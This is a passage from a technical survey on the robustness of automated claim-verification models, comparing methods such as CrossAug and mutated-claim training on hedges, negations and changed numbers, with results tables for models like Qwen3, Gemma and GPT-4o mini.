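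### Hedged claims

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that makes the writer less committed to a claim. Some hedges, such as "may", keep the claim about the same subject, while others, such as "some suggest", turn it into a claim about what people think. The verdicts below are based on a literal reading of the claims.

| Claim | Evidence: Lind won two medals | Evidence: Lind won exactly one medal |
|---|---|---|
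| Lind may have won two Olympic medals. | Supported | Refuted |
| It is doubtful that Lind won two Olympic medals. | Refuted | Supported |
| Insiders say that Lind won two Olympic medals. | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| The public doubts that Lind won two Olympic medals. | Not enough information | Not enough information |

Claims with "may" are also hard to label when the evidence doesn't mention medals. An annotator could answer "supported", because nothing rules out two medals, or "not enough information", because nothing suggests them, so the instructions have to specify which label to use.

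In AdvERSEM's published example of a hedge that reverses the verdict, the hedged claim is that the general public doubts that the screenwriter Andrew Kevin Walker was born in 1864. Walker was born in 1964, so the original claim is false and the hedged one should be "supported" under AdvERSEM's rule. But a page that gives Walker's date of birth doesn't show what the public doubts. If the other hedges are similar, GPT-4o's 50% score on them is weak evidence of how well it understands hedging.

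Wu and colleagues measured the effect of hedging more finely in October 2026, by recording how often each of their eleven models answered "supported" over its ten runs. When a language model had rewritten the claims in a more cautious tone, all eleven verifiers gave this answer more often, whether the evidence supported the claim or refuted it. These are the results for three of the larger models:

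| Model | Supported claims, original | Supported claims, cautious | Refuted claims, original | Refuted claims, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.9% | 93.8% | 31.5% | 39.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 81.6% | 86.2% | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.2% | 83.1% | 19.8% | 25.9% |

Inserting one cautious word, such as "approximately", had a smaller effect in the same direction, raising the rate for refuted claims by one to four percentage points in every model. Decorative words such as "noteworthy" had no consistent effect.

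Some of the increase is reasonable. "Approximately 46.6%" is compatible with more figures than "46.6%", so a table with a slightly different figure refutes the exact claim but may support the approximate one. Adding "approximately" shouldn't help if the table gives a completely different figure, but the averages don't separate these cases.

The same shift can help one verifier and harm another. Gemma 4 31B already accepted most supported claims, and the cautious rewriting lowered the share of claims it judged correctly with both supporting and refuting evidence from 61.0% to 55.7%. Qwen3-VL-4B had accepted only 68% of supported claims, and its F1 score rose from 0.710 to 0.745.

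### Adding mutated claims to the training data

Dhole and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B on about 700 claims from FEVER2.0, first on the ordinary claims alone and then with mutated versions added. The table shows the average score over the eleven mutation types and the scores for some of them.

| Test claims | GPT-4o mini, untrained | Ordinary claims | With mutations | Llama, untrained | Ordinary claims | With mutations |
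|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over types | 76.3% | 78.4% | 85.0% | 65.2% | 74.5% | 77.1% |
| Added "not" | 65% | 82% | 94% | 59% | 94% | 82% |
| "Hardly" | 70% | 55% | 80% | 50% | 65% | 60% |
| Hedge, verdict reversed | 60% | 60% | 80% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Reversed structure | 85% | 95% | 85% | 75% | 90% | 85% |

(A summary table in the paper gives untrained Llama an average of 79.2%, but its scores by type average 65.2%.)

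Adding mutations to the training data helped GPT-4o mini more than ordinary training did. Ordinary training lowered its score on "hardly" from 70% to 55%, though that is a difference of only three claims. Llama gained mostly from the ordinary claims, and adding mutations made it worse on plain negation.

Both models improved on hedges that reverse the verdict, but they may have learned only AdvERSEM's rule that "people doubt X" has the opposite verdict to X. GPT-4o produced the training labels and nobody corrected them by hand, so the labels for reversed verdicts were probably often wrong. The same problem affects the larger test sets that Dhole and colleagues labelled automatically. If only 40% of the labels for reversed claims are right, a perfect verifier choosing between two verdicts would score about 40% on those claims.

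Adding mutations also gave the models more training examples, which could explain part of their gain. In natural language inference, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited examples were no more useful than a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust to difficult tests.

AdvERSEM's results on unaltered claims also suggest that the benefit of training on mutations depends on how much ordinary data is available. Adding mutations raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 80.0% to 82.9% when the training data included a third of the original claims, but lowered it from 89.7% to 86.3% when it included all of them. That drop disappeared, leaving accuracy at 89.7%, when the researchers chose more mutations of the types the model had got wrong more often.

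*ScienceJudge* (2026) describes a system trained on false claims that imitate common mismatches between scientific claims and their evidence. The system's development score rose from 0.8124 to 0.8692, and it won a 2026 competition with a score of 0.6890. But it also combines the answers of several models, including GPT-5.5, so training on mutated claims doesn't account for all of the improvement. The development score is also optimistic because the developers used the development claims to choose and tune the system.

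### CrossAug: changing the evidence as well

If a program adds only false versions of true claims to the training data, a verifier can learn to recognise the generated wording and ignore the evidence. Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, reduced this problem by altering the evidence to match the new claim.

They began with the supported claims in FEVER. A language model called BART, which they had trained on pairs of true and false claims, rewrote each one to make it false. A program then found the words that had changed, looked for the same words in the evidence and made the same replacement there. If BART changed "Bergen" to "Stockholm" in a claim about Lind's birthplace, the result would be four training pairs:

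| Claim | Original evidence: she was born in Bergen | Altered evidence: she was born in Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Lind was born in Bergen. | Supported | Refuted |
| Lind was born in Stockholm. | Refuted | Supported |

If BART replaced more than three words, the program kept only the new claim and did not change the evidence, because longer replacements often produced illogical evidence.

The symmetric test has the same layout, but here nobody checked the labels by hand. The labels are correct when the changed detail is a birthplace, because a person has only one. But if BART changes "two medals" to "three medals", CrossAug still labels the original claim as refuted by the altered evidence, even though under FEVER's convention someone who has won three medals has also won two.

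Lee and colleagues trained BERT five times with each method and averaged the results. *Fool Me Twice* is a dataset from a game in which people wrote claims to deceive other players.

| Training data or method | FEVER | Symmetric test | Adversarial claims | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.2% | 58.8% | 49.7% | 40.8% |
| With paraphrased claims | 84.3% | 59.0% | 52.5% | 40.6% |
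| With false claims only | 85.7% | 61.0% | 52.0% | 43.1% |
| With altered evidence only | 85.9% | 67.1% | 51.5% | 43.7% |
| CrossAug | 85.3% | 68.9% | 51.8% | 44.2% |
| Product of experts | 86.5% | 65.3% | 51.1% | 46.7% |

Training on false claims alone raised the symmetric score by about two points, while training on altered evidence alone raised it by eight. The verifier learns from altered evidence that the same claim can have different verdicts, as it does from the real revisions in VitaminC.

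CrossAug helps much less on tests other than the symmetric one. It gained about two points on the adversarial claims, less than training on paraphrases did, and on *Fool Me Twice* it did worse than product of experts, which adds no new examples. Its advantage on the symmetric test may come partly from training on pairs built the same way as the test's.

CrossAug was especially useful with little data. A model trained on 1% of FEVER plus the generated pairs did better on the symmetric test than one trained on all of FEVER without them. CLEVER, a 2023 method that subtracts the output of a claim-only model, beat CrossAug by at least 5.85 points on unbiased claims, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

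### Mutations absent from training

A verifier trained on some kinds of mutation may improve on those but still fail on others. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested this in natural language inference with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. After training on pairs that differed by inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on other insertions but 55.0% on negations. When trained on the same number of ordinary examples, it scored 69.3% on negations.

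They explain the loss with an example about two children eating a pizza. If the training edits always change "eating" to "drinking", the verdict changes while the number of children stays the same. The number then seems irrelevant to the verdict, so the model learns to ignore it and fails when a test changes "two" to "three".

Joshi and He also analyzed this in a simple linear model where the genuine and misleading signals are equally strong. Training on edits makes the model ignore every signal that the edits leave unchanged. This usefully removes the misleading signals, but it also removes the genuine ones that nobody edited. In their setting, the model performs worse than one trained without edits if the edited features carry less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the genuine signal, measured by the squared length of its mean vector.

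Training on one type of edit sometimes improved accuracy on another. On yes-or-no questions, training on single-word replacements raised accuracy on phrase replacements from 69.0% to 80.8%, probably because the two types are similar. Training on more types of edit, without adding examples, also improved accuracy on a different dataset.

In the most direct recent test on claims, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary claims and on claims with five of their six types of changed number, then tested it on the type they had left out. The first four columns of figures show the share of false versions the model rejected, and the last shows the share of true versions it accepted. Scores without this training exclude answers in the wrong format.

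| Type tested | Untrained | Ordinary claims only | All six types | The other five types | True versions accepted, other five types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 85.1% | 8.6% | 95.7% | 97.8% | 54.0% |
| Range | 82.4% | 9.5% | 95.8% | 95.3% | 65.8% |
| Number words | 69.6% | 7.4% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Random number | 87.0% | 12.5% | 99.5% | 94.0% | None exist |
| Negative number | 27.3% | 7.7% | 98.1% | 67.3% | None exist |
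| Masking | 8.9% | 5.6% | 100.0% | 13.4% | None exist |

The abstract says that the gains generalise to unseen types of change, which is true of random numbers and of false approximations and ranges. But the gains did not carry over fully to any of the three types that have both true and false versions. A model that had never trained on approximations accepted only 54% of the true ones, compared with 89% after training on all six types. It had apparently learned to treat "about" as a sign that a claim was false, not to compare the approximate figure with the exact one. The same happened with ranges. A model that had never trained on number words accepted the true versions but missed over a third of the false ones.

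Training on a single type of mutation could do even more harm. A model trained only on random replacements accepted 18% of true ranges, compared with 95% for one trained only on ordinary claims.

AdvERSEM reports a similar result for names. Its mutated training claims seem to have come only from edited graphs, while a separate program swapped names and numbers directly in the text. Dhole and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on FEVER2.0 and tested it on AVeriTeC. Adding the mutated claims to the training data raised its score from 38.7% to 67.7% on hedges that reverse the verdict, but lowered its score from 35.6% to 28.9% on name swaps that reverse the verdict. The unreliable automatic labels affect both results.

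Training carried over better to a new language. Aarnes and Setty trained their model on English claims with all six changes, then tested it on Spanish claims. It rejected 97.1% of the true claims made false by a changed number, compared with 73.7% for the untrained model, though the latter figure covers only the quarter of cases in which the untrained model answered in the right format. The share of true versions accepted hardly changed, at just under 80%.

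A small trained model can also have a high average but still do badly on some types of mutation. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters rejected 88.4% of the false versions after training on all six types, while GPT-5.4 Pro, without such training, rejected 74.0%. But GPT-5.4 Pro did better on false approximations, ranges and number words. Most of the small model's advantage came from masked and negative numbers, the two types whose labels are most open to dispute.
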